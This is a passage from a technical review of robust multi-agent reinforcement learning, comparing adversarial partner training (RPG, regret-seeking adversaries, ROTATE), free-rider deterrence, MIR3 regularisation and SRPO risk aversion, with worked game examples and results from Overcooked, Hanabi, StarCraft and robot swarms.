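Let $p$ be the probability that the learner plays A. Its expected reward is $p$ against C, $1-p$ against D and $-1$ against E. The reward against E is the lowest for every $p$, so the adversary always plays E. That reward doesn't depend on $p$, so training doesn't change $p$. A learner that always played A before training still does, and still gets 0 from a stranger who plays D.

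Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage because the training objective leads an agent to act against its own interest in the underlying game. They propose allowing only rational partners, whose policy is a best response to at least one policy that the learner might play. C is rational because it is the best response when $p$ is above one half, and D is rational because it is best when $p$ is below one half. E is excluded because, for every $p$, either C or D earns at least 0.5.

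Without E, the adversary plays whichever of C and D the learner handles worse, so the learner gets the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. The learner does best by playing A half the time, which guarantees 0.5. But it then also averages 0.5 with its normal partner, where it used to get 1. In a game with several moves, it could often avoid this loss by watching its partner first.

The rationality test also excludes partners that a designer may care about. A marine that wanders away from the battle or a cook who freezes is presumably not playing a best response to anything its teammates could do. Rational adversaries represent competent strangers with different habits, so a team that must cope with malfunctioning teammates still needs to train with faults.

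### Manipulators

A learning algorithm can't easily check whether a policy is a best response to some other policy. Rational Policy Gradient (RPG) avoids the need for this check by splitting the adversary's role between two agents, a base agent and a manipulator. The base agent learns only to increase its own reward. The manipulator plays with it in a separate copy of the game, and chooses its own actions so that the base agent learns behaviour that is difficult for the learner to handle.

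In the game above, suppose the learner plays A. If the manipulator plays B in its copy of the game, the base agent learns to answer with D. When the base agent is back with the real learner, it keeps playing D, and the learner gets 0. The manipulator could never teach the base agent to play E, because E never benefits the base agent.

One round of training goes as follows.

1. The program makes a temporary copy of each base agent. The copy plays with its manipulator and takes one or more learning steps towards a higher reward.
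2. The updated copies play in the real game, and the program measures how well they serve the adversarial aim, such as a low score for the learner.
3. The program works out how a small change in the manipulator's behaviour would have altered what the copy learned, and through that the result in the real game. It adjusts the manipulator accordingly.
4. The real base agent takes one ordinary learning step with its manipulator.

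With $\theta$ for the base agent's parameters, $\theta^M$ for the manipulator's, $U$ for the reward they earn together and $O$ for the adversarial aim, the first three steps are

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha_1\nabla_{\theta}U(\theta,\theta^M),\qquad \theta^M\leftarrow\theta^M+\alpha_2\nabla_{\theta^M}O(\theta').$$

The manipulator can affect $O$ only through $\theta'$, that is, through what the base agent learns. After training, the program discards the manipulators. A learner with no adversarial aim doesn't need a manipulator and trains in the usual way.

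A base agent that has practised only with its manipulator may play badly with anyone else because it is unfamiliar with them, and the manipulator could lower the learner's score just by keeping the base agent unfamiliar with other partners. RPG therefore adds some games between the base agent and its real partners to the training data, with a small weight (0.1 in Overcooked and Hanabi). These partner-play data keep the base agent competent in the situations where the program evaluates it. If the weight is too large, the manipulator loses all influence.

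### Blocked plates and a change of direction

Lauffer and colleagues tested RPG in matrix games, Overcooked, cut-down versions of Hanabi with three or four colours, and STORM, a grid game in which two agents collect red or green coins and score when their coins match. They compared it with self-play and with several existing adversarial methods.

One of these, adversarial diversity, trains agents to score highly with their own partner and badly with each other, in the hope of producing different strategies. CoMeDi is a later version designed to prevent sabotage. In Cramped Room, the scores were as follows:

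| Method | With own partner | With the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 240 | 240 |

In the first two rows, the agents stood in front of the plate dispenser whenever they met an unfamiliar partner, so nobody could serve soup. This made it look as if training had succeeded in finding incompatible strategies. With RPG, the agents stopped blocking the dispenser.

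The 240 in the last row is good evidence that RPG prevents sabotage but hardly any evidence that it adds robustness, because ordinary self-play agents already scored 257 in this kitchen with partners they hadn't trained with in Gessler and colleagues' experiments. RPG agents also cooperated better across training runs than self-play agents in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, which are harder tests. In the small Hanabi games, the gap between RPG and self-play with a larger bonus for unpredictability was much smaller.

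RPG can also search a trained agent for weaknesses. One self-play agent scored 240 in Cramped Room and always moved clockwise around its partner. An ordinary adversary beat it by blocking the plates. The rational adversary instead learned to move anticlockwise, which is a perfectly good way to play, and the pair scored 4.6. The search isn't reliable, though, and succeeded in two of five attempts according to an earlier version of the paper.

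The clearest test of training against adversaries comes from a version of STORM in which the agents can't see each other. After training, Lauffer and colleagues froze each learner and trained a new rational adversary to find partners with which the learner did badly but another agent did well.

| Training | Reward at end of training | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.16 |
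| Harmful adversary | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmful adversary with RPG | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Regret-seeking adversary | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Regret-seeking adversary with RPG | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 0.98 | 0.25 |

The learner trained against an unrestrained adversary earned nothing, as in the matrix game. With RPG, the same kind of training produced a learner that was robust to attack. But the variant that did well in the kitchens was barely better than self-play here, so the benefit depends on the adversary's aim as well as its rationality. The attack also closely resembles the training method in the fifth row, which probably inflates that method's score. A second rational attack, aimed only at lowering the score, left even the self-play agent with 0.96, so surviving it is weak evidence that a learner is robust.

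RPG took three times as long to train as adversarial diversity, which took about twice as long as self-play. There is also no proof that the base agents end up rational.

### Reward or regret

Another way to deal with hopeless partners is to change how the adversary judges the learner. *Regret* is the best reward anyone could have earned with a given partner, minus what the learner earned:

$$R(\pi,\sigma)=U^*(\sigma)-U(\pi,\sigma),$$

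where $\pi$ is the learner's policy, $\sigma$ the partner, $U$ the learner's reward and $U^*$ the highest reward possible with that partner. If a partner makes every response equally useless, $U^*$ and $U$ are equal and the regret is zero. An adversary looking for high regret has no reason to pick such a partner.

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, apply this to a fixed pool of partners. (Ad hoc teamwork means working with unfamiliar teammates without prior agreement.) Their adversary controls only how often the learner trains with each partner and can't add new ones.

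Suppose the pool has a capable partner and an obstructive one, and the learner can either rely on its partner or work alone.

| | Capable partner | Obstructive partner |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on partner | 10 | 0 |
| Work alone | 4 | 2 |

An adversary that minimises reward always picks the obstructive partner, because the learner earns at most 2 with that partner and at least 4 with the capable one. The learner therefore trains only with the obstructive partner and learns to always work alone. When it is later paired with a capable partner, it earns 4 instead of the 10 it could have earned.

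Working alone gives the learner a regret of 6 with the capable partner and 0 with the obstructive one, while relying on the partner gives 0 and 2. If the learner relies on its partner with probability $t$, its expected regret is $6(1-t)$ with the capable partner and $2t$ with the obstructive one. The worst-case regret is lowest when these are equal, at $t=0.75$, where both are 1.5. The adversary's best mix is 75% obstructive and 25% capable, because with any other mix the learner could get its expected regret below 1.5 by always choosing the same response.

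That 75% is also the threshold $c/(c+g)$ from the first section, with $c=6$ and $g=2$. A regret-seeking adversary sets the training mix at the point where the tight and loose responses are equally good. The resulting learner averages 8.5 with a capable partner and 0.5 with an obstructive one, compared with 4 and 2 for the learner trained on worst-case reward. The better choice depends on whether the designer is more worried about a very bad result or a missed opportunity.

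If the learner earned a reward of 0 with the obstructive partner whichever response it chose, the reward-minimising adversary would still send that partner every time, and the learner would learn nothing. The regret-seeking adversary would send only the capable partner.

### Worst-case reward does better than expected

Villin and colleagues first tried both criteria in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The training pool had nine simple strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. They then moved to two Overcooked kitchens with ten trained partners whose preferences differed, for instance in how much they valued the other cook's reward. The control sampled the same partners equally often. These are the scores with unfamiliar partners:

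| Training mix | Dilemma: average | Dilemma: worst partner | Dilemma: largest regret | Kitchens: average | Kitchens: worst partner | Kitchens: largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case reward | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Worst-case regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Equal | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |

In the dilemma, training on each criterion gave the best result on that criterion's own measure. The learner trained on worst-case reward practised almost entirely against a player that always defects, and never learned how to respond to a cooperative one. Its largest regret was 9, which equals the loss to each player when two copies of an always-defecting player meet and earn 3 points each over three rounds instead of 12.

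In the kitchens, training on either worst-case reward or regret roughly doubled the score with the worst partner compared with equal sampling. Worst-case reward gave the higher average. The two criteria's results for largest regret were too close to tell apart, given a standard error of 28 points for the regret-trained learners. On a separate set of benchmark partners, worst-case reward did best on all three measures, with an average of 273.8 against 206.8 for regret and 171.8 for equal sampling.

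This result only seems to contradict the objection that harmful partners teach nothing, because the adversary chose the worst of ten competent cooks, which is much milder than inventing the worst possible cook. Villin and colleagues assume that no partner in the pool is hopeless, which is reasonable in these kitchens because the partners had all learned to cook. They also made the adversary pick a partner at random 5% of the time, so the learner kept training with all of them.

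Regret is also hard to measure in practice, because it requires an estimate of the best possible reward with each partner. Villin and colleagues estimated this by training a separate agent for each partner, and suspect that their estimates were too rough. *JaxAHT* (2026), a large comparison of methods for cooperating with unfamiliar teammates, supports this suspicion, because some general-purpose learners scored higher with a partner than the agent trained specially for it. If the best possible reward is 10 but the estimate is 6, a learner that earns 5 has a measured regret of 1 instead of 5. The adversary will then neglect that partner because it is hard to learn to work with.

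### Regret isn't enough if the adversary can invent partners

When the adversary learns its own policy, it can choose sabotage because sabotage raises regret. In another of Lauffer and colleagues' matrix games, one of the partner's actions earns 1 if the learner plays A and 0 if it plays B. A second action earns 0.9 with A and −1 with B, so it is worse whatever the learner does. But if the learner plays B, its regret is 1 against the first action and 1.9 against the second, so the adversary picks the second, which the rationality test would have ruled out.

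In *ROTATE*, Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) measured how often training partners sabotage a five-round game where either player can take an action that costs the team a point and ends the game. Partners trained to maximise regret from the start of the game were almost certain to take that action in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. They could cooperate with the one partner they had trained with while ruining the game for anyone else.

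The ROTATE method rewards the partner for being good to work with as well as for the learner's regret. Let $V^*$ be the partner's score with its best possible teammate, $R_{\max}$ the highest such score that any partner could have, and $R_{\min}$ the lowest score any partner could inflict on the learner. If the partner maximises regret plus $\lambda V^*$, then

$$V^*\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda R_{\max}+R_{\min}}{\lambda+1}.$$

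At $\lambda=0$, which is plain regret, this guarantees only $R_{\min}$, so there may be no agent that can score above the minimum with the partner. If scores range from 0 to 100, $\lambda=4$ guarantees a partner with whom some agent could score 80.

A partner that is competent at the start of the game can still sabotage it later. For example, a robot cook might work well until its partner comes close, then stop for the rest of the episode. Its ideal teammate keeps its distance, so the cook never stops. ROTATE therefore also scores the partner from the situations it reaches with the learner, and partners trained this way almost never chose the ruinous action. The example is also a problem for the rationality test, because a partner can be a best response to one teammate and still sabotage situations which that teammate never reaches. RPG's partner-play data probably discourage such sabotage,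 but the definition of rationality doesn't forbid it.

ROTATE had the highest average score on a foraging game and four of the five standard kitchens. In the fifth, Asymmetric Advantages, training against a partner that minimises reward did best. Each cook there can finish a soup alone, so a learner that expects no help loses little. In foraging and Forced Coordination, where no agent gets far alone, the same training did worst of the methods compared. Making the partners as cooperative as possible wasn't always best either. On Counter Circuit, learners did best with strangers when their training partners had been trained with an intermediate weight on cooperation.

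A simpler safeguard is to prevent the adversary from learning sabotage. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to imitate a varied set of cooperative players in the cooking game Overcooked, then froze it. Their adversary can only choose which kind of player the network imitates. With human partners, the learner scored higher than agents trained by five competing methods. However, the adversary can't find a weakness in the learner that none of the imitated players would expose.

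With equal computing budgets and careful tuning, *JaxAHT* found no method that was best on every task. The three strongest were ROTATE, CoMeDi and FCP, the pool method from the Overcooked comparison, which uses no adversary. CoMeDi's partners were the ones that blocked the plates, so a learner can evidently still learn a good deal from a pool that includes some saboteurs. *JaxAHT* didn't include RPG.

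### Partners that exploit the team

In the cases so far, the team shares one reward. When each agent has its own reward, a partner may deviate because it gains by doing so, with harm to the others as a by-product. A learner may be able to change such a partner's behaviour by making exploitation unprofitable.

*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) studies free-riders in a simple game. At each of 100 steps, six agents each decide whether to claim one unit of a resource or yield. A lone claimant gets the whole unit. If $m\ge2$ agents claim, each gets $(1-c)/m$, where $c$ is the fraction wasted in the dispute. If nobody claims, the unit goes to whoever has the least. A fair team avoids waste by yielding or taking turns, but a free-rider that always claims can then take everything.

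Savcı measures exploitation by the free-riders' share of the total, relative to a fair share:

$$\rho=\frac{N\sum_{i\in D}u_i}{n_D\sum_i u_i}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents, $D$ is the set of free-riders, $n_D$ is the number of free-riders and $u_i$ is the amount agent $i$ has collected. A value of $\rho=1$ is fair. With one free-rider among six agents, $\rho=6$ means the free-rider took everything.

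Contesting a free-rider's claim raises the other agent's share of that unit from 0 to $(1-c)/2$. The hard part is to do this only when a free-rider is present, since needless disputes waste the resource. Savcı's agents see how often each of the others has claimed, and they learn when to contest by practising with free-riders.

The kind of free-rider used in training made a large difference when Savcı tested each team with a new exploiter trained against that team. Teams that had practised with a free-rider that always claims had a $\rho$ of about 1.8 to 2.2, so the exploiter took 30% to 37% of the total. Teams that had practised with learned exploiters had a $\rho$ of about 1.2 to 1.5, or 20% to 25%. Training with one learned exploiter, a group of four or a growing collection of past ones gave similar results, although Savcı compared all three only at the two lower levels of waste. With no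 free-rider present, the teams trained against the growing collection still collected at least 98% of the resource.

The exploiter in this test, however, responds to punishment. Against a well-trained team, it claimed almost nothing for the first three quarters of the game and waited until near the end to claim, when the team had little time left to retaliate. A free-rider that always claims, regardless of the consequences, did much better against the same teams. Its $\rho$ rose from 1.28 at $c=0.3$ to 3.93 at $c=0.9$, which is 65% of the total. Training with learned exploiters had taught the teams deterrence, which doesn't work on a partner that ignores threats.

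At $c=1$ a dispute destroys the whole unit, so contesting gains nothing at that step, much as no row helps against column E. But simple hand-written rules that punish a free-rider on later steps held learning exploiters to exactly $\rho=1$. So a situation with no good immediate response may still be worth practising if later consequences affect the partner's choices. In a task with one shared reward, the threat of punishment doesn't deter a partner bent on harm, because that partner loses nothing when the reward falls.

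Random perturbation never produces an exploiter. A partner whose actions the program replaces at random will claim as often after a punishment as before it, so the learner can't discover from the data that punishing works. The only visible benefit of contesting is the immediate share, which is 5% of a unit at $c=0.9$. The partner that always claims doesn't respond to punishment either, so its results are the nearest available guide to random replacement. Savcı didn't test random replacement, and it may well do worse, because a random partner doesn't even claim persistently.

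### The case for plain noise

Random replacement can't concentrate on hopeless situations, and those it does produce have little effect on what the learner prefers. In the first matrix game, suppose the partner normally plays C, but with probability $\varepsilon=0.3$ its action is replaced by a uniform draw over the three columns. The partner then plays C 80% of the time and D and E 10% each, so row A earns $0.8-0.1=0.7$ and row B earns $0.1-0.1=0$. Column E lowers both payoffs by 0.1, so it doesn't change the difference between them.

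Random deviations that the learner cannot recover from waste some of its practice. In ROTATE's five-round game, a partner that would otherwise cooperate picks the ruinous action at random in 10% of rounds at $\varepsilon=0.3$. About 59% of games would still reach the end, compared with about 40% at $\varepsilon=0.5$. The learner still gets far more useful practice than it would with a partner that ruins the game deliberately.

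The same arithmetic shows that noise doesn't remove the learner's weakness against D in the matrix game, because the learner keeps playing A at any noise rate below 100%. Noise also doesn't fix the agent that always circles clockwise, because random replacement almost never produces a partner that keeps walking the other way. A rational adversary can find such a partner.

Noise works much better when the learner can see the deviation before it has to respond. If the learner in the matrix game saw the partner's column first, the 10% of games with D would be enough to teach it to answer with B, and it would lose nothing when the partner played C. Column E would do no harm, since both answers to it are equally bad. Uniform noise is therefore a sensible default for brief, visible slips in a team with a shared reward. An adversary is worth adding to prepare for unfamiliar partners that behave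 consistently and for partners that exploit the learner, provided that a limit on its attacks, a fixed pool of competent partners or a test of rationality stops it from wrecking the task. Risk-averse training, which gives bad outcomes extra weight without searching for them, falls between the two.

None of the main experiments here included a learner trained with random replacements, so there is no direct comparison showing how much the adversary adds in these tasks.

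## Regularisation and risk aversion as alternatives to injected actions

Training can also change the learner's objective and leave the partner's actions unchanged. MIR3, a method from *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), lowers the reward of agents whose actions depend heavily on what they have observed. The paper extends a 2023 preprint of the same title.

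MIR3 trains agents with normal partners only, to avoid practising every combination of failures. In a swarm of ten robots, there are 1,023 possible groups that might fail. RADAR and similar methods sample these groups in training, so each one may come up only rarely.

### Penalising dependence on the past

The *mutual information* between an agent's history $h$ (everything it has observed and done) and its action $a$ is

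$$I(h;a)=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(h,a)}{p(h)\,p(a)}\right]=\mathbb E_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,p(\cdot))\big],$$

where $p(a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ overall. It measures how much the history helps to predict the action. Suppose a partner goes left or right equally often. A learner that always copies it has a mutual information of $\log 2$, or 0.69. A learner that always goes left has a mutual information of zero, and so does one that tosses a coin.

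A partner's mistake can change the learner's actions only through what the learner observes, so mistakes mislead the learner less when its actions depend less on its observations. For example, a marine that has learned to follow its teammate everywhere will follow it even when it leaves the battle by mistake.

MIR3 replaces the reward $r_t$ with $r_t-\lambda I(h_t;a_t)$, where $h_t$ and $a_t$ now cover the whole team and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact mutual information is too hard to compute, so MIR3 estimates it with a network that learns to predict actions from histories. The estimate rises with the gap between the probability this network gives to the real actions and the probability it gives to actions from other moments. Because only the reward changes, the method works with any cooperative learning algorithm.

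MIR3's penalty resembles the bonus for unpredictability that Forkel and colleagues used in Hanabi. That bonus pulls an agent towards choosing all actions equally often, whereas the penalty pulls it towards its own usual mix of actions, so a marine that nearly always needs to attack can keep doing so.

However, mutual information is an average over the histories that occur in training. Histories that only a deviating partner would produce contribute little to that average, so the method relies on the network's weaker reactions generalising to them. The penalty discourages useful reactions as well as harmful ones, so it seems a poor fit for Hanabi, where players learn about their own cards mainly from hints.

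### What the lower bound shows

MIR3 comes with a lower bound on robustness. Let $J(\pi)$ be the team's reward in normal play plus its reward under the worst attack, averaged over the possible groups of attackers, with an entropy bonus added to both. Then

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \sum_t\mathbb E\big[r_t-\lambda I(h_t;a_t)\big],$$

where the expectation is over normal play. The derivation assumes that the agents can't change the rules of the environment, and it treats sequences of play as exponentially more probable the more reward they earn.

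If rewards are never negative and the agents choose from a finite set of actions, the inequality holds because $J$ contains the normal reward and its other terms are zero or more, which has nothing to do with adversaries. The right-hand side is also highest at $\lambda=0$, so ordinary training maximises a tighter version of the same bound. The bound therefore doesn't justify adding the penalty in such tasks.

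It could mean more where rewards can be negative, but the derivation in the preprint has a gap. The derivation estimates the reward under attack from normal games by weighting steps more heavily when an adversary would have been likely to choose the recorded action. A correct weight for step $t$ is the product of the probability ratios for all steps up to $t$, because earlier deviations affect the team's state. The preprint uses only the ratio for step $t$, which leaves out the effect of states that the team reaches only through deviations. The support for MIR3 therefore comes from its experiments.

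### MIR3 in StarCraft and on real robots

In the preprint, the researchers added MIR3 to QMIX and MADDPG and tested it on six StarCraft maps. They compared it with methods that train against adversaries. M3DDPG, ROMAX and ERNIE treat every other agent as a potential adversary, while ROM-Q considers separate cases of which agents have been corrupted. After training, the researchers froze each team and trained a new worst-case adversary to control one of its members. They gave the team extra units so it could still win.

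MIR3 teams did best under attack on all six maps with both algorithms, and they did as well as ordinary teams, or slightly better, when there was no attack. Ordinary MADDPG agents followed the corrupted marine forward without shooting. The adversarially trained MADDPG teams rarely did that, but they stopped concentrating their fire on one enemy at a time. MIR3 teams avoided both problems, and they also did best when the adversary controlled two units.

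The penalty's strength, $\lambda$, needs careful tuning. On one map, values up to 0.0005 helped, and higher values ruined performance with and without attacks. The researchers chose 0.0005 from these results, so they used adversaries to tune the method but not to train it.

The penalty has a surprisingly large effect for its size. The true mutual information for four marines with about ten actions each can't exceed 9.2, which at the chosen $\lambda$ is a penalty of less than 0.005 points per step. If a perfect battle earns 20 points, as in the EIR-MAPPO experiments, that seems too small to explain the effect, so the estimated mutual information is probably far higher than the true value. A designer therefore can't work out a sensible $\lambda$ in advance from the rewards.

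MIR3 needs much less computation than its competitors. The table gives seconds per training epoch:

| Method | StarCraft, MADDPG | StarCraft, QMIX | Robot swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| MIR3 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Fastest method with adversaries | 0.40 | 0.98 | 1.57 |

The extra time is between 3% and 17%, against 42% to 157% for the fastest competitor, ERNIE.

For the swarm task, the researchers trained ten agents in simulation to gather in one place, then copied the policies onto ten small wheeled robots in an arena two metres square. One or more of the robots ran an adversarial policy. The MIR3 robots earned 14.29% more reward than robots trained by the best competing method. Robots trained by plain MADDPG failed to gather at all. In the other swarms, one or more robots followed the adversary astray. In simulation, MIR3 agents chased an adversary that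 ran away, so the penalty had not stopped them from reacting to others.

Li and colleagues add a quadrotor swarm and a third algorithm, MAPPO, and again find that MIR3 is the most robust. According to the preprint, however, adversarial training might be better where only a few kinds of failure are possible.

### Preparing for partners close to the current ones

In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026), each agent prepares for a partner that does harm without straying too far from how its partners behave now. Its objective is

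$$U_i^{\tau}(x_i,x_{-i})=\min_p\Big\{U_i(x_i,p)+\frac1\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,x_{-i})\Big\}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the agent's strategy, $x_{-i}$ is its partners' current strategy, $p$ is the strategy an imagined adversary plays in their place, and $U_i$ is the agent's expected reward. The adversary chooses $p$ to minimise the whole expression. Moving away from $x_{-i}$ increases the second term, so the adversary does so only when it reduces the agent's expected reward by more than that increase. The adversary behaves like the normal partners when $\tau$ is near zero and can do almost anything when $\tau$ is very large.

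For a single decision, the solution has a simple form. If $u(b)$ is the agent's expected reward when its partner takes action $b$, the adversary picks $b$ with probability

$$p(b)\ \propto\ x_{-i}(b)\,e^{-\tau u(b)}.$$

It therefore takes the partner's existing habits and makes the harmful ones more common.

### The closeness penalty and the perturbation rate compared

Take the version of the tight and loose example in which only one of the partner's five wrong actions is ruinous. The tight response earns 10, or 0 after the ruinous action. The loose response earns 8, or 6 after it. Suppose the partner's policy picks its normal action 95% of the time and each wrong action 1% of the time. The formula then gives the following results, where the last two columns show the agent's objective:

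| $\tau$ | Ruinous action against tight | Ruinous action against loose | Tight | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 9.90 | 7.98 |
| 0.25 | 11% | 2% | 9.58 | 7.97 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 3% | 8.19 | 7.97 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 3% | 7.31 | 7.96 |
| 1 | Over 99% | 7% | 4.60 | 7.94 |

Raising $\tau$, like raising the perturbation rate $\varepsilon$, gives slips more weight, and setting either to zero gives ordinary training. The learner switches to the loose response when $\tau$ reaches about 0.53.

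Random replacement never causes that switch because it spreads its draws over all six actions and picks the ruinous one too rarely (see the first section). The adversary puts nearly all its extra weight on the one action that does harm. Once the learner plays loose, the adversary gains little from the ruinous action and goes back to choosing it rarely, whereas noise at a fixed $\varepsilon$ continues at the same rate.

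Noise has the advantage that random replacement can produce any action. The adversary multiplies the probabilities in the partner's policy, so it can never take an action to which that policy gives a probability of exactly zero. This matters less in practice because agents trained with an entropy bonus keep some probability on every action, and the adversary's weights grow exponentially. If the ruinous action had a probability of one in a million instead of 1%, the switch would come at a $\tau$ of about 1.7.

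The adversary can also sustain a deviation over many steps in a row, which independent noise almost never does. Choosing an action of 1% probability with certainty incurs a penalty of $\log(100)/\tau$, which is 0.46 points per step at $\tau=10$. Ten such steps incur a penalty of 4.6 points, so the adversary benefits if they make the learner lose more than that.

### How SRPO trains the agents

Finding the exact worst partner at every update would be too slow, so Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO) trains one alongside each agent.

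1. Agent $i$ plays the task with its own adversary, which takes the place of its real partners.
2. The program updates the agent with PPO to raise its reward with that adversary.
3. It updates the adversary to lower the agent's reward, with a penalty for differing from the real partners' current policies.
4. It does the same for every other agent and repeats the cycle.

The real partners affect an agent's training only through the penalty in the third step. As the partners learn, the adversaries have to follow their changing behaviour. This deters most self-sabotage, except when the damage is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

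Qu and colleagues prove that a simplified version converges in two-player games with one move, under very restrictive conditions. For two identical players with two actions each, the proof requires an entropy bonus so large that neither player takes its better action more than about 61% of the time. The experiments used far smaller bonuses.

### Why risk aversion discourages free-riding

Qu and colleagues study tasks in which agents share a reward but each loses points for its own effort. Suppose both agents receive 1 point if at least one of them works, and each agent that works loses 0.4 points. If only one works, neither gains by changing alone. The worker would drop from 0.6 points to 0 by stopping, and the idle agent would drop from 1 point to 0.6 by starting.

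Now suppose the idle agent thinks its partner will stop working with probability $q$. Staying idle then earns $1-q$ on average, so working is better once $q$ exceeds 0.4. A risk-averse agent in effect trains with an adversary that raises $q$, because a free-rider does worst when its partner is idle.

Their theorem measures free-riding by the gap $\delta$ between the two players' expected effort costs. No equilibrium has a gap larger than $\delta$ once

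$$\tau>\frac{C}{\delta^2},$$

where $C$ depends on the game and the entropy bonus. Halving the permitted gap may therefore take four times as much risk aversion.

Risk aversion can even raise reward. In another example, two robots push an object towards a target one unit away, and each robot's reward falls as it uses more force. With almost no risk aversion and an entropy bonus of weight 1, each pushes with an average force of 0.33, which is too little because each leaves part of the pushing to the other. At $\tau=1$ the force is 0.4, the best level for both. As $\tau$ approaches 2 the force nears 0.5, and both get less reward than with no risk aversion, because the penalty for the extra force outweighs the benefit of moving the object closer to the target.

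These results depend on private effort costs. Most tasks in the earlier sections have none, so the theorem says nothing about them.

### SRPO with unfamiliar partners

The main comparison is with IPPO, which trains each agent separately with PPO and has no adversary. In a small kitchen with a penalty for each movement, all 30 IPPO runs produced a free-rider that let its partner do the walking. Free-riders from different runs scored badly when paired. With SRPO, both agents shared the work, scored higher in training than IPPO agents, and did as well with unfamiliar partners as they had in training. FCP, the pool method from the Overcooked comparison, scored much lower than SRPO here. Its pool came from self-play and contained similar partners, and the agent trained with them learned to free-ride.

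In a game of tag, where two agents chase a third, SRPO agents scored slightly lower than IPPO agents with their training partners, but their scores fell much less with new ones. In a simulated warehouse, the researchers trained teams of four robots and tested teams of ten. IPPO robots collided more often as the team grew. SRPO robots collided less often, and they performed as well as IPPO robots in the original team of four.

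Qu and colleagues also trained small language models to solve school maths problems in pairs. Each model answered, read both answers, and revised its own twice. SRPO raised the share of problems that both models got right by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the pair. With an untrained partner from another model family, the trained model's own accuracy rose by 1.7 to 8.5 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

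A larger entropy bonus alone didn't produce the same robustness in the kitchen or in tag, although Forkel and colleagues had found it very effective in Hanabi. SRPO's setting, $\tau$, seems easier to choose within a task than MIR3's, since SRPO beat IPPO with values across several orders of magnitude. The setting varies more between tasks, and the researchers used 10 in the kitchen and 0.01 in a small version of Hanabi.

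### Risk-averse quantal equilibrium

SRPO looks for a *risk-averse quantal response equilibrium*, which combines risk aversion with imperfect choice. In an ordinary quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but still sometimes choose worse ones. A common version gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u(a)}$, where $u(a)$ is the action's expected reward and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The risk-averse version replaces the expected reward with an objective like the one above, in which an adversary has slightly changed the partners' behaviour. The players are in equilibrium if none can do better on its own objective by changing strategy.

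In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026), the RQRE-OVI algorithm learns the value of each joint action and then computes this equilibrium in every state. Part of the equilibrium's appeal is its stability when value estimates change slightly. Suppose two players earn 1 point each if both choose A, $\alpha$ points each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. A program that always selects the better Nash equilibrium switches completely from A to B if its estimate of $\alpha$ moves from 0.99 to 1.01. A quantal equilibrium, if it is unique, changes smoothly with the estimate.

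The equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique only with enough randomness or risk aversion, though Gonzales and colleagues treat it as always unique. With little risk aversion, Qu and colleagues find three such equilibria in the working-or-idle game above.

### The price of caution in Stag Hunt

In the two-player game Stag Hunt, robustness can lower expected reward. A player who hunts hares always earns 2, while a player who hunts the stag earns 4 if the partner does too and nothing otherwise.

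A player that cares only about average reward should hunt the stag if its partner does so more than half the time. For a risk-averse player, the objective above gives a stricter rule. The stag is worthwhile only if

$$\frac{s}{1-s}>e^{2\tau},$$

where $s$ is the chance that the partner hunts it. At $\tau=1.47$, the partner must be more than 95% reliable.

Random replacement would never have this effect in the one-move game. If the partner normally hunts the stag and the program draws replacements equally from both options, the partner still hunts the stag more than half the time at any $\varepsilon$ below 1. The learner therefore keeps hunting it too, so it gains no protection but gives up no reward.

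Gonzales and colleagues used a longer version on a 9 × 9 grid, where the agents first had to walk to the animals. Weakly risk-averse teams settled on stags and earned about 60 points per episode. Strongly risk-averse teams settled on hares and earned about 20. (The paper defines a high $\tau$ as more risk-averse but labels its experiments the other way round. Agents with no risk aversion also chose stags, which suggests that the labels in the experiments describe the agents correctly.)

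### A partner that keeps making the same mistake

After training, the researchers replaced one agent's action with a fixed one, such as always moving in the same direction, with probability $\delta$ at each step. They chose a fixed action because the effects of uniform noise tend to cancel out. Random steps left and right leave a partner roughly where it was, whereas repeated steps left take it to a wall. At $\delta=0.3$, any three consecutive actions have a 2.7% chance of all being replaced by the fixed one. If replacements are instead drawn uniformly from six actions, the chance of replacing all three with a particular sequence is 216 times smaller.

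They measured the share of its undisturbed reward that each team kept as $\delta$ rose. In Stag Hunt, the strongly risk-averse teams kept most of their reward, while the others' share fell sharply. This measure overstates the benefit of caution, because the cautious teams earned only 20 points when undisturbed and the others earned 60. Even if a cautious team lost nothing, the others would have to lose more than two thirds of their reward before it scored higher than they did.

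The Overcooked results are more encouraging, because teams with different levels of risk aversion earned similar rewards when undisturbed. At $\delta=0.3$ in Cramped Room, moderately risk-averse teams kept 60% to 80% of their reward, while teams with weak or no risk aversion and teams trained to play a Nash equilibrium kept less than 40%. However, these noise tests used only one training run per setting, so some of the gap may come from luck in training.

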